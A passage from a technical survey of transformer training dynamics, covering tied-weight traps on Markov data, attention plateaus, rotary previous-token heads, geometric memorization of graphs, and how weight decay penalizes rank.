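Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Local to Global*, studied a one-layer transformer that either learns the intended rule, which is to predict the next token from the current one, or gets stuck predicting the overall token frequencies. The training data are sequences of 0s and 1s in which each token depends only on the one before it. The next token is 1 with probability p after a 0, and 0 with probability q after a 1. A model that ignores its input can do no better than predict a 1 with probability p/(p + q), the overall share of 1s.

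Suppose a 0 is followed by a 1 with probability p = 0.5, and a 1 is followed by a 0 with probability q = 0.8. The probability of a 1 is then 0.5 after a 0 and 0.2 after a 1, and the overall share of 1s is 0.385. Predicting a 1 with probability 0.385 everywhere gives a cross-entropy loss of 0.666, while using the correct probability after each token gives 0.619. Because p + q is greater than 1 in this example, a 1 is less likely after a 1 than after a 0. When p + q is less than 1, a 1 is more likely after a 1, so tokens tend to repeat.

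In trained networks of this kind, the weight matrices have rank one and share a single direction α. The researchers therefore restrict the network to weights of this form:

token vector = e(x − ½)α

W₁ = (|w|/√d) **1**αᵀ and W₂ = (w/√d) α**1**ᵀ.

Here x is the current token, d is the length of the token vectors, **1** is a vector of 4d ones, and W₁ and W₂ are the feed-forward matrices. e sets the size of the embedding, and w sets the size and sign of the feed-forward layer's effect. A third number, which scales the contribution of attention, is close to zero in trained networks, so the main theorem sets it to zero. The current token then reaches the output only through the residual connection and the feed-forward layer.

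The network also uses weight tying, meaning that the vector that embeds the tokens also reads out the prediction. The embedding size e therefore enters the output twice. The log-odds of predicting a 1 are higher after a 1 than after a 0 by

A = e²(1 + 2w|w|).

The rule requires A = log[(1 − p)(1 − q)/(pq)], which is −1.39 in the example and positive whenever p + q < 1. If e is zero, A is zero, and the output bias alone produces the overall frequency.

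Near e = 0, gradient flow with the bias kept at its best value gives

de/dt ≈ 2c(1 + 2w|w|)e,

where c = pq(1 − p − q)/(p + q)² is the covariance between one token and the next. With small initial weights, the factor in parentheses is close to 1. If tokens tend to repeat, c is positive and e grows exponentially, like a channel in a two-layer linear network. In the example, c is −0.071, so e shrinks toward zero at a rate of about 0.14.

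A can be negative only if the feed-forward weight w falls below −1/√2, or about −0.71. But w changes at a rate proportional to e²|w|, so it almost stops moving as e shrinks. The quantity e² − w² − sign(w) log|w| stays constant during training, so if e starts at 0.02 and w at −0.02, w changes by only 0.04 percent before e reaches zero. The logarithm also prevents w from crossing zero.

Weight tying creates this trap because tied weights are equal, so their product e² can't be negative. If two separate numbers replaced e², they could take opposite signs, and their product could become negative even with w at zero. Gradient flow would then move away from the origin whatever the sign of c.

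| Data | Initial weights | Where gradient flow ends |
|---|---|---|
| p + q < 1 | Small and random | The rule, with high probability |
| p + q > 1 | Small and random | Overall frequencies, with high probability |
| p + q > 1 | w below −0.71 and e not zero | The rule |
| Either | w negative and e² > w² − log\|w\| − 0.847 | The rule |

The condition in the last row can be used without knowing p and q. At w = −1, it requires |e| > 0.39. For the full network, Makkuva and colleagues recommend initializing every embedding entry to 0.5, every entry of W₁ to 1 and every entry of W₂ to −1. On data with p = 0.5 and q = 0.8, training from the usual random weights with standard deviation 0.02 reached the loss obtained by predicting the overall frequencies, while training from the recommended weights reached the loss obtained by predicting with the rule.

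Predicting the overall frequencies is a local minimum rather than a saddle point, so longer training by gradient flow doesn't help the network escape it. The theorem covers only the restricted network, but in experiments, full networks with small random weights became approximately rank-one, and those that started with rank-one weights stayed that way. A further theorem, which includes attention with linear scores, shows that gradient flow converges, but not which starting weights lead to the rule.

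This failure occurs because tied weights start with an effect of the wrong sign, and gradient descent removes that effect instead of reversing it. Too little rank isn't the cause, since rank-one weights can represent both the frequencies and the rule. Uniform attention plays almost no part, because the frequencies come from the output bias.

### Why attention lags the output layer

In tasks that do require attention, the slope of a softmax explains much of the delay. Suppose a head gives token j the weight aⱼ, and let vⱼ be that token's value vector. The head's output is o = Σ aⱼvⱼ. Raising token j's score changes the output by

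∂o/∂sⱼ = aⱼ(vⱼ − o).

Attending more to a token helps only if its value vector differs from the current attention-weighted average in a direction that lowers the loss. If all the value vectors are equal, the gradient of the attention scores is zero. Each score's gradient is also multiplied by the token's attention weight, which is 1/n when attention is uniform over n tokens. This is consistent with the first stage of Chen and Luo's two-stage theory, in which value weights grow while queries and keys stay small.

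*Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (Han and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) proves that the order of learning can matter. The main task is to decide whether a string of any length contains a particular symbol, which the model must identify from labeled examples. The model has one attention score αᵢ and one output weight βᵢ for each of d symbols. It computes an attention-weighted average of the output weights and subtracts 1. For the string "caba" under uniform attention, the output is (β_c + 2β_a + β_b)/4 − 1. The model can solve the task by giving the target symbol an output weight of 2, giving all other symbols 0, and attending only to the target when it is present.

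If all the output weights start at zero, the attention scores initially have zero gradient. One gradient step on the output weights raises the target's weight above the others, because the target occurs only in strings labeled 1. A large step on the attention scores then shifts attention toward the target, and further training of the output weights brings the error as close to zero as desired.

Training only one of the two layers fails for some targets. So does taking one gradient step on the attention weights from uniform attention and then training the output weights, whatever the initial output weights are. Random output weights give attention a gradient, but that gradient may not point toward the target.

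The table compares these schedules with joint training, which updates both layers at every step. It gives test accuracy averaged over 50 runs with random initial weights. In the recall task, the model has to find the token that followed the current one earlier in the sequence. A fixed first layer supplies each position with the preceding token. The last column is for a task in which a string must contain two target symbols, and the model has four heads for this task.

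| Training schedule | One symbol | Recall | Two symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Attention only | 50% | 2% | 94% |
| Output only | 86% | 16% | 75% |
| Attention, then output | 76% | 26% | 91% |
| Output, then attention, then output | 100% | 100% | 93% |

In the one-symbol task, joint training followed the same order without any schedule. With 50 symbols, the output weights had already separated by about step 31, when the target's attention weight first clearly exceeded the others. Its lead was almost complete by step 127.

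On the two-symbol task, however, attention-only training did about as well as the schedule that begins with the output layer, possibly because at least one of the four heads started with random output weights that already favored a target. The order of training may therefore matter less in models with many heads. The one-symbol task has no position information, so its theorems describe how attention selects tokens, not positions.

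### Sparse attention patterns appear in steps

*Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* studies tasks in which token positions matter. Each new token depends on the previous 12 tokens, which are divided into three groups of four. Nearer groups have more influence. Tokens within a group count equally, so the ideal attention head averages over one group and ignores the others.

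At the start of training, all three heads attended uniformly. They then all concentrated on the nearest group. Later, one head moved to the middle group while the other two stayed, and eventually each head attended to a different group. To check what the model had learned at each stage, the researchers compared its predictions with those of models that could attend to only 4, 8 or 12 previous tokens. The full model's predictions came close to those of each restricted model in turn. It therefore learned to use each group of tokens at the same time as it learned to attend to that group.

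No stage corresponded to an average over all 12 positions. Attention started out uniform, but the first lasting solution already distinguished between groups of positions. Each group has its own randomly chosen effect on the next token, so a single average over all the groups would mix largely unrelated effects.

A simplified model whose heads started out identical learned only the first pattern, because nothing made the heads diverge. When the three groups had equal influence, the model learned one pattern and then the other two together. Smaller training sets also led to fewer stages. With 600 training sequences, the model gave little weight to the farthest group even after it had overfitted the data, so too little data can keep a model from learning a weaker position rule.

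### Supplying the correct attention pattern

If learning where to attend causes the plateau, supplying the correct attention pattern should shorten it. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, using one-layer, eight-head transformers. The input was a row of random bits, and each output bit was the parity of a fixed subset of them, meaning whether the subset contained an odd number of 1s. The model had to discover each subset.

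With 16 input bits and subsets of eight, the model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers added a constant to every head's attention scores at the correct positions, training converged in under 1,000 steps. With subsets of three, the model learned without this help, but its loss fell in sudden drops. During one drop they examined closely, two heads changed from roughly uniform attention to attending to the correct subset for a single output bit.

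Subsets of eight may be so hard because uniform attention over the input bits passes on only the number of 1s. The best prediction from that number explains only 1/C(S, s) of the variance in the parity of s bits, where S is the number of input bits and C(S, s) is the number of subsets of size s.

| Subset size, out of 16 bits | Variance that the count of 1s can explain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.25% |
| 2 | 0.83% |
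| 3 | 0.18% |
| 8 | 0.008% |
| 15 | 6.25% |
| 16 | 100% |

For a subset of all 16 bits, uniform attention is already correct. Baherwani and colleagues likewise found that models had the most difficulty with subsets of about half the input. With 32 bits, the models almost never learned any subset within 10,000 steps except those of one bit or all 32. The calculation doesn't predict difficulty exactly. The count of 1s explains slightly more about pairs among 32 bits than about triples among 16, but the models could learn the triples and generally couldn't learn the pairs.

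Longer inputs also delayed learning when the pattern was simple. In a second task, four-layer transformers had to predict the next state of a row of cells, where each new cell depends on three neighboring cells in the previous state. The plateau lengthened as the row grew, and with 512 cells no model made progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers biased attention toward the three relevant cells, the plateau lasted only about 100 steps at every row length.

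By giving the model part of the answer, these interventions show that the remaining computation is easy to learn once attention is correct, but they don't explain why attention takes so long to become correct. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, supplied other parts of a solution to a small transformer. When they fixed the embeddings and the query and key weights at their trained values and retrained the later layers from random weights, the plateau disappeared. When they instead supplied the trained feed-forward weights, or the trained embeddings and output layer, the plateau remained.

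Evidence from language models is less controlled because no single correct attention pattern is known. Baherwani and colleagues used Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, which have public checkpoints from throughout training. In one test, a model had to complete the second copy of a string. This ability appeared at different times in runs that differed only in their random initial weights, and some small models never acquired it. Larger models acquired it earlier on average.

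The researchers then copied attention patterns from the first checkpoint that succeeded into the one before it. Replacing the patterns of 16 heads recovered most of the missing performance. Two of these heads had changed from attending roughly uniformly to attending to the previous token or the token to be copied. However, the researchers selected the 16 heads for their effect on the same example, and the checkpoints are usually 1,000 steps apart, which would hide any smaller stages between them.

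Many of Pythia's heads already put most of their weight on the first token in early checkpoints, so not all heads start these transitions from uniform attention. The researchers excluded heads that were moving further toward the first token. In a test where the model had to work out which of two people received something, one head first attended strongly to the wrong name and then switched to the right one, so learning a pattern at that point in training can mean correcting an earlier one.

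### Nearly parallel hidden states

A hidden state is the vector that represents a token inside the network. If attention adds the same large vector at every position, the hidden states become almost parallel and the outputs tend to repeat. Gopalani and Hu observed both effects in a task where the input is 16 numbers. The first output copies the first number, and each later output is the sum of two neighboring numbers modulo 17.

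Within about 50 steps, about 80 percent of the model's neighboring outputs were identical. The average cosine similarity between hidden states, excluding the first output position, rose to about 0.95. If each state is the sum of a shared vector and an individual vector, and the individual vectors have equal lengths and are perpendicular to the shared vector and to each other, then a similarity of 0.95 means that the shared vector accounts for 95 percent of each state's squared length. Such a network still represents differences between positions, but they make up only a small part of the output layer's input.

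The similarity between hidden states rose sharply at the attention layer's output but not at its input, so attention produced the shared component. Between about steps 50 and 150, the loss hardly fell while the weights changed steadily, as in the earlier linear examples. Attention was already moving toward the correct positions, and the hidden states were becoming less alike.

Gopalani and Hu also multiplied the attention scores at the correct positions by a constant during training. A factor of 10 from the start reduced the peak similarity to about 0.6 and shortened the plateau. Factors of 0.5 and 0.2 made both the plateau and the similarity last longer. Changing attention alone therefore changed how parallel the hidden states became.

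The main model used linear attention, in which scores of zero produce no output, so uniform softmax attention can't be the whole explanation. The paper reports similar results with softmax attention, which suggests that different attention mechanisms can produce a strong shared component early in training.

The first output is an exception to the idea that models learn averages before positions. During the plateau, the model already copied the first number correctly, even though this requires using one particular position. It had not yet learned the later outputs, each of which requires attending to two numbers and adding them.

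Larger models show similar signs early in training. Gopalani and Hu found repetitive outputs and nearly parallel hidden states in early checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo, another openly released family of language models. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) reports that representations collapse rapidly at the start of pretraining in OLMo models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion. These results aren't direct evidence of low-rank weights, because a network with high-rank weight matrices can still produce nearly parallel hidden states.

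### The order in which language models learn token statistics

The simplest statistics of a text are unigram frequencies, which record how often each token occurs. Bigram frequencies record how often one token follows another. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) tested when Pythia models learn each of these statistics. They generated text that matched only the unigram or only the bigram frequencies of the training data, and measured each checkpoint's loss on it.

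The loss on unigram text reached its low point first, followed by the loss on bigram text, both between about 64 and 256 training steps out of 143,000. The losses then rose until about step 1,000, as the models learned to predict structure that the artificial text lacked. The losses later fell again, apparently because the models had begun to infer the statistics of the artificial text from the context. The random seed made very little difference.

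Belrose and colleagues also proved that if each token is represented as a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the entry for that token and zeros elsewhere, the unigram frequencies are the means of these entries and the bigram frequencies are the means of products of two entries. A model that learns unigrams before bigrams therefore learns averages before correlations.

We can infer little about attention from this order, however, because predicting the next token from bigram frequencies requires only the current token, which the residual connection supplies. Attention becomes necessary when the prediction depends on earlier tokens.

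In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) tested these longer dependencies by training a four-block transformer similar to BERT, which fills in masked words, on Wikipedia articles. They then measured its loss on artificial versions of the articles that preserved interactions only among a limited number of tokens. For about 20 passes through the data, the loss fell in nearly the same way on all versions. After about 60 passes, the loss had stopped falling on the versions limited to interactions among few tokens but was still falling on the version that preserved interactions among more tokens.

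A smaller experiment used data in which tokens interact in groups of four and a model with three layers of simplified attention. The loss plateaued at the best solution based on pairs of tokens, then at the best one based on triples. The last layer changed first, then the middle layer, then the first. Residual connections (also called skip connections) explain this order because they deliver the input tokens directly to the last layer, which can start learning from them at once. The gradients of the earlier layers stay small until the later layers' weights have grown.

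A low-order statistic can still depend on position. The simplified attention in Rende and colleagues' experiment has a separate trainable weight for every pair of positions, so even the solution based on pairs can encode which positions interact. Their results support the claim that transformers learn simple interactions before complex ones, which is different from learning token averages before positions.

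### When the current token comes first

In its first gradient step, a model with a residual connection and a separate output matrix can learn which token tends to follow the current one. Im, Oh and colleagues (2026) prove this in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* for transformers with attention layers but no feed-forward layers. In their setup, tokens enter as one-hot vectors and all weights start at or very near zero.

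At the start, the residual connection passes the current token to the output matrix W_O unchanged, and the model predicts each of the V tokens in its vocabulary with probability 1/V. The first step, with step size η, then sets W_O to approximately ηB, where

Bᵢⱼ = P(i)[P(j | i) − 1/V].

Here P(i) is the frequency of token i, and P(j | i) is the probability that token j follows it. For the two-state chain with p = 0.5 and q = 0.8, both entries in the row for token 0 are zero, because equal probabilities are already correct after a 0. In the row for token 1, the entry is 0.115 for a next token of 0 and −0.115 for a next token of 1. So the first step moves toward the rule on the same data where the tied network got stuck predicting the overall frequencies.

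The matrix also contains the overall frequencies. Adding and subtracting P(j) gives

Bᵢⱼ = P(i)[P(j) − 1/V] + P(i)[P(j | i) − P(j)].

The first term is a rank-one channel that makes frequent tokens more likely after every token. The second term is the current token's own effect on the prediction. If most tokens change the next-token probabilities only slightly, the first term is larger. A model could then appear to learn unigram frequencies first even though it starts learning both terms at the first step. This would be compatible with the order observed in Pythia.

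The other weights grow more slowly. To leading order, the value matrices grow in proportion to η² and the query-key matrices in proportion to η⁴. After five steps with η = 0.005, the coefficients that multiply the data statistics are 0.025 for the output matrix, 0.00025 for the value matrices and about 0.00000002 for the query-key matrices. The statistic that drives the value matrices includes an average over all earlier tokens, as expected under uniform attention. This model therefore still learns the average of the context before selective attention, but it learns the association between the current token and the next one before both.

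The guarantee covers only the beginning of training, which is five steps for a three-layer model with 200-token sequences and a step size of 0.005. In an experiment on short children's stories, the learned weights stayed close to the predicted ones for much longer. With a step size of 0.05, the cosine similarity between them was still at least 0.9 after 30 passes through the data. It was still above 0.7 after 100 passes, when the loss had fallen from 8.00 to 5.35. Im and colleagues also found strong agreement with token associations in early checkpoints of a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, except in the first layer's attention weights. Because that model has feed-forward layers and several heads, they compared patterns of similarity between tokens instead of the weights.

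A transformer can also learn to copy each token from its own position before it learns any useful attention. In *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024) trained a BERT model to fill in the missing entries of low-rank matrices. Before its loss suddenly dropped, the model copied its input, including the masked entries. Its attention heads developed patterns relevant to the task only when the loss dropped. A residual connection makes copying easy because each entry is already present at the position where the model has to output it.

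MLP-Mixer can learn position rules sooner than a transformer because it combines positions through trained weights that don't depend on the tokens, rather than through queries and keys. In Baherwani and colleagues' parity task, where each output always depends on the same positions, it learned about ten times as fast as a transformer. It did worse than the transformer on the task with rows of cells, probably because it had to learn the three-cell pattern separately at each position, whereas attention can apply one pattern everywhere.

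## When low-rank structure supports a local rule and when it replaces one

An attention head that gives every token the same query and the same key cannot score tokens by their content. If its scores contain no position information either, it attends uniformly. But with rotary position encoding, the same head can attend almost entirely to the previous token, so low rank can be part of a local rule. Low-rank structure can also replace a local rule. When a task only requires storing separate pairs of tokens, a model can instead learn embeddings that reflect all the pairs together.

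### Identical queries and keys under rotary encoding

Rotary encoding splits each query and key into pairs of entries and treats each pair as a point in a plane. At position i, it rotates pair ℓ by the angle iθ_ℓ, where each pair has its own frequency θ_ℓ. When the head multiplies a query at position i by a key at position j, only the difference between the two rotations affects the result. If every token has the same query and the same key, then

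score(i, j) = Σ A_ℓ cos(θ_ℓ(i − j) + φ_ℓ).

Here A_ℓ is the product of the two points' distances from the origin, and φ_ℓ is the angle between the points. Neither depends on the tokens, so the score depends only on the offset i − j.

To favor an offset Δ, the head needs φ_ℓ = −θ_ℓΔ, which makes every cosine equal to 1 at that offset. The table shows the cosines for Δ = 1 and three frequencies.

| Offset | θ = 1 | θ = 0.1 | θ = 0.01 | Sum |
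|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.54 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.54 |
| 7 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 2.78 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.31 | 0.90 | 1.60 |

The highest frequency separates the previous token from its neighbors, but on its own it would favor offset 45 almost as much. The middle frequency rules out that offset. The lowest frequency barely changes over short distances and contributes little.

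If the first of n tokens attends to itself and each later token attends only to the one before it, the attention matrix has rank n − 1. The queries and keys that produce it can still have rank one.

### Heads that look back a fixed distance

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, looked for such heads in Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They ran 500 prompts of 6,000 tokens through each model and selected the heads whose average attention at a single offset from 0 to 4 was at least 0.1. Uniform attention would give about 0.001.

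For each head, they stacked the unrotated queries of all tokens into one matrix and the unrotated keys into another. For each matrix, they divided the square of the largest singular value by the sum of all the squared singular values. This ratio is the reciprocal of the stable rank and equals 1 for a rank-one matrix. In each model, the average ratio over the selected heads exceeded 0.9 for the queries, the keys or both, and it was lower for the other heads. The table lists three heads that attend to the previous token.

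| | Gemma, layer 0 | Llama3, layer 14 | Qwen2.5, layer 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to previous token, real text | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Attention to previous token, random tokens | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Top share, queries | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Top share, keys | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Top share, hidden states | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Top share, W_Q | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Top share, W_K | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

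Cheng and colleagues used random-token prompts to test whether these heads depend on the meaning of the text. They drew every token independently from the whole vocabulary. Most heads kept more than half of their original score, and many scored higher than on real text. The pattern was less robust in some heads, such as one in Qwen2.5, where attention at offset 4 fell from 0.114 to 0.049.

The formula for the score assumes that the queries and the keys are both identical across tokens, but only the queries of the Qwen2.5 head in the table meet this assumption. Its keys need 33 directions to account for 95 percent of their squared singular values, so its scores can vary with the token at position j, although the random-token result suggests that position matters more. An average of 0.1 could also mean that a tenth of the tokens put all their attention on one offset and the rest put none on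 it. *WavePrune* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which nearly all tokens must put nearly all their attention on the same offset.

To test the role of rotation, Cheng and colleagues left about a tenth of the frequencies unrotated, choosing them from the high, middle or low range. When they chose high frequencies, the Gemma head's attention to the previous token fell from 0.904 to 0.043. Choosing middle or low frequencies left it at 0.902. The Llama3 and Qwen2.5 heads responded similarly. Another Gemma head, however, fell from 0.333 to 0.274 whichever range they chose, so high frequencies don't explain every case.

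### Where the identical queries come from

The table also shows that neither the hidden states nor the weight matrices are close to rank one. The queries become nearly identical because of how the two interact. In the first layer of Gemma and Llama3, all token embeddings have a similar component along one direction, and W_Q and W_K respond mainly to that direction. Qwen2.5 adds a bias vector to every query and key, and this vector is large enough to outweigh the differences between tokens.

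In the earlier copying task, a signal common to all inputs delayed learning of their differences, whereas here a common signal provides the constant query and key that let rotation determine the attention scores. Measuring the weights alone would not reveal this, because W_Q can have many large singular values even when its input hidden states vary little along the directions it amplifies.

Cheng and colleagues also prove that gradient descent can learn a previous-token head under similar conditions. Their model has two attention layers with one head each. The task is again in-context linear regression, with each label in its own position right after its input. The first head must connect each label with the input before it so that the second head can find labels whose inputs match the new input.

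Training first updates the first layer's query weights, which start at zero. In a prompt of N tokens, the first head ends up putting all but a fraction of order 1/√N of its attention on the previous token. A second stage trains the other layer until the loss is small. The theorem requires that prompts be much longer than the number of distinct inputs, and that the cosines of the high frequencies add up to a sharp peak at one offset and a nearly constant value elsewhere. The most active frequencies in the three language models roughly satisfy the second condition.

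However, the proof assumes the rank-one structure. Every token embedding contains the same vector c, and the first layer's queries and keys depend only on c. Every gradient of the query matrix is then an outer product with c, so the matrix stays rank one throughout training. The theorem shows that gradient descent can find the right offset when the queries and keys are identical, but not that it would make them identical.

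Some heads in Llama3 and Qwen2.5 also favor offsets between 500 and 5,000, though their average attention at these offsets is only about 0.001. The queries or keys of these heads are again close to rank one. A single Llama3 head favors dozens of offsets between 563 and 3,574, a pattern that looks more like recurring peaks in a sum of cosines than a rule about one useful distance.

### Storing edges separately or together

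The second case concerns memorized facts. Suppose a model has to memorize a graph, which is a set of nodes connected by edges. Given node u, it must predict a neighbor v. It could give each node an arbitrary embedding φ, nearly perpendicular to the others, and store the edges in a matrix

W = Σ φ(u)φ(v)ᵀ,

with one term per edge. The score φ(u)ᵀWφ(v) is then high only if u and v share an edge. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, call this associative memory. In the alternative, geometric memory, the embeddings themselves represent the graph. In its simplest form the score is φ(u)·φ(v), and it reflects how close two nodes are even if they never appeared together in training.

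Their main test uses a graph with many separate paths leading out from one root. The model memorizes every edge in both directions. For some of the paths, it also learns to predict the node right after the root when given the node at the far end. With associative memory, doing this for one of the other paths would take one backward lookup per edge, without writing down the intermediate nodes. The researchers expected this to be extremely hard to learn, and their models did fail when the embeddings were frozen.

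With trainable embeddings, both a transformer and Mamba, an architecture without attention, trained on 75 percent of the paths and reached up to 100 percent accuracy on the remaining paths. The graphs had up to 50,000 nodes, with paths of six to ten steps. Nodes on the same path had similar embeddings, so the model could find the first node by comparing the root's neighbors with the node at the far end of the path.

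The path questions didn't cause this structure, because it also appeared when the researchers trained models on the edges alone. They rule out several other simple explanations as well:

- The models had enough capacity for associative memory. On small graphs, the same architecture could memorize the edges with frozen embeddings.
- Explicit penalties weren't responsible, since the structure also appeared without weight decay or dropout.
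- Associative memory wasn't slower to learn. On small graphs it formed in two steps, while geometric memory took about 100.
- Geometric memory wasn't much simpler. For sparse graphs, associative memory needs at most twice as many bits or twice as large a norm.

Learning here happens in the reverse order from the copying task. The model can fit each edge separately first and develop the global structure later. This structure changes how the model stores the edges and makes questions about whole paths easier to answer. The model still predicts the edges correctly, so the structure isn't a shortcut that keeps it from learning them.

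### Leading eigenvectors and distances

The proposed explanation starts from the adjacency matrix, which has a 1 for each pair of connected nodes and a 0 for every other pair. Its leading eigenvectors vary slowly across the graph, so they reflect the graph's large-scale structure.

In a ring of 12 nodes, the largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix is 2, and its eigenvector is constant, so it doesn't distinguish the nodes. The next two eigenvalues are both 1.73, and their eigenvectors give each node its coordinates on a circle. If these coordinates serve as embeddings, the score between two nodes is 0.87 for neighbors, 0.5 for nodes two steps apart and −1 for opposite nodes. The adjacency matrix has rank 10 and is 0 for all pairs that aren't neighbors. The two circular eigenvectors account for a quarter of the sum of its squared entries, but they order all pairs by distance.

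The leading directions also dominate counts of multi-step routes, because each step multiplies a direction by its eigenvalue. After six steps, the circular directions have grown 27 times as much as the next pair, whose eigenvalue is 1.

These two directions predict neighbors imperfectly because every node's highest score, 1, is with itself, and the ring has no edge from a node to itself. Directions with negative eigenvalues, whose values alternate between neighboring nodes, can correct this. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found such zigzag patterns in deeper models and in models with separate input and output embeddings.

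To study the geometry without competition from associative memory, they trained a two-layer linear network with tied input and output embeddings, similar to Node2Vec, a method for representing graphs as vectors. The embeddings had 100 dimensions, many more than the number of nodes, but the network learned only two for a ring, using cross-entropy loss and no explicit penalty. The weaker directions faded during training, whereas under the squared loss analyzed by Saxe and colleagues they would eventually grow too. By the end, the directions that remained were in the null space of the matrix that multiplies the embeddings in the gradient, so the gradient was close to zero.

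The paper proves this behavior only in part and doesn't establish exactly which solution the two-layer network reaches. It also leaves open why deeper models prefer geometric to associative memory when both fit the data. Matrix completion doesn't obviously explain this preference, because the training data contain every edge, so no entries are missing. But the paper notes that the data may not fully determine the scores, since different scores can give the same predictions. An implicit bias toward low rank could therefore still influence which scores the model learns.

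The transformers' embeddings were less orderly than those of the two-layer network. Noroozizadeh and colleagues conjecture that transformers mix the two kinds of memory.

### When memorization leaves no geometry

A later experiment found graphs that transformers memorize without any visible geometry. *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?* (Reddy, Manohar and Turlapaty, 2026) trained small transformers to predict which node follows another in 60-node graphs. Accuracy exceeded 99.9 percent on every type of graph. The paper then measured the rank correlation between distances in the graph and distances between final-layer representations.

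| Graph | Correlation, single steps | Correlation, walks of eight nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Directed chain | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Directed ring | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Three edges per node | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Ring with some random long-range edges | 0.63 | 0.52 |

Reddy and colleagues attribute the difference to symmetry. When nodes are interchangeable in the task, many arrangements of the embeddings fit equally well, and nothing favors the one that preserves distances. In support of this, rewiring a regular ring until it had no symmetries left increased the correlation.

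The growth equations for linear networks suggest another explanation, which the paper doesn't test. In a directed ring, each node has one successor, so the table of successors is a permutation matrix whose singular values all equal 1. As in the copying task with uncorrelated inputs, no singular direction grows faster than the others. A ring with edges both ways does have leading singular directions, but when the number of nodes is even, the alternating patterns are as strong as the smooth ones. A distance measure could then miss zigzag geometry. This might explain why the paper reports that edge direction was not the main cause of its results.

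### Exact facts in few dimensions

A low-dimensional embedding can keep individual facts distinct. Copying 100 separate numbers requires a matrix of rank 100, but choosing the right one of 100 tokens only requires that token to score highest. If the tokens are spaced evenly around a unit circle, each has its highest dot product with itself, so a score matrix of rank two is enough to choose correctly every time. But the margin is small. A token scores 1 with itself and 0.998 with its neighbors, so the scores have to be about 1,500 times larger before softmax gives the right token 90 percent of the probability.

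*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) shows how a transformer can use more dimensions to store facts about N subjects, such as a person's birthplace and occupation. Each of R relations matches subjects to answers at random, so there is no large-scale structure to exploit. The paper proves that an embedding dimension proportional to R log N is enough. Each subject's embedding contains the codes of all its answers, and a small feed-forward network selects the one for the queried relation.

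Trained models developed this structure too. When the researchers froze the feed-forward network and suitably reset the subject embeddings for a new set of facts, the network selected the right answers without retraining. This structure uses about as many parameters in total as a lookup in the weights, because the facts have moved into the embeddings. The embeddings are geometric in that they reflect relationships between tokens, but they preserve each fact instead of a summary of the whole set.

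### Routing and content

Whether low rank helps or harms a local rule depends on which part of the computation has low rank and what that part has to distinguish. The queries and keys of a previous-token head only have to select an offset. Rotary encoding supplies the positions, so every token can use the same query and the same key.

A rule such as "attend to the most recent comma" needs more than one shared key direction, because the comma's offset changes from sentence to sentence. The keys must differ between commas and other tokens, which takes at least one more direction. Low rotary frequencies suit this kind of matching because their rotation changes little with distance. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) uses them to find relevant tokens far back in a long text.

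Once a head attends to the previous token, the value path W_OW_V has to pass on which token it was. If this product had rank one, the head could pass on only a single number, even if it attended to the right position. In the theorem of Cheng and colleagues, the value matrices are identity matrices, so the model combines rank-one routing with full-rank content. Likewise, in the ring of 12 nodes, the two circular directions are enough to judge distance but not to predict neighbors, because the corrections needed to predict neighbors lie in the other directions.

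## Weight decay and training after the data are fitted

In the earlier sections, low rank came from the order in which gradient descent learns, with no penalty in the loss. Two other mechanisms can lower the rank later in training, even without small initial weights. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, can permanently remove weak directions from factored weights. Also, when training continues after a model fits its data, some weights keep growing, in a direction that depends on whether the query and key matrices are separate.

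### How weight decay penalizes rank

With plain gradient descent, weight decay has the same effect as adding λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights to the loss, where λ sets the strength of the decay. For a single matrix, the sum of the squared entries equals the sum of the squared singular values. A direction with a small singular value adds almost nothing to this penalty, so there is little pressure to remove it.

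If the matrix is a product W = AB, the penalty applies to A and B instead. Write ‖A‖² for the sum of the squared entries of A. Many pairs of factors give the same W, and the cheapest pair satisfies

min ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) = σ₁ + σ₂ + …

The right-hand side is the nuclear norm of W. To see that no pair costs less, take the singular directions uₖ and vₖ of W. Then

σₖ = uₖᵀABvₖ ≤ ½(‖Aᵀuₖ‖² + ‖Bvₖ‖²),

because the product of two vectors is never more than half the sum of their squared lengths. Adding up these inequalities gives the nuclear norm on the left. The right-hand side adds up to at most ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²), because the uₖ are perpendicular unit vectors, and so are the vₖ. A pair reaches this minimum if it splits every channel evenly, with columns √σₖuₖ in A and rows √σₖvₖᵀ in B.

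For example, let W be the 2×2 diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1, whose nuclear norm is 5. The factors A = W and B = I give a weight decay penalty of (17 + 2)/2 = 9.5. If both factors are instead diagonal with entries 2 and 1, the penalty is (5 + 5)/2 = 5, which equals the nuclear norm.

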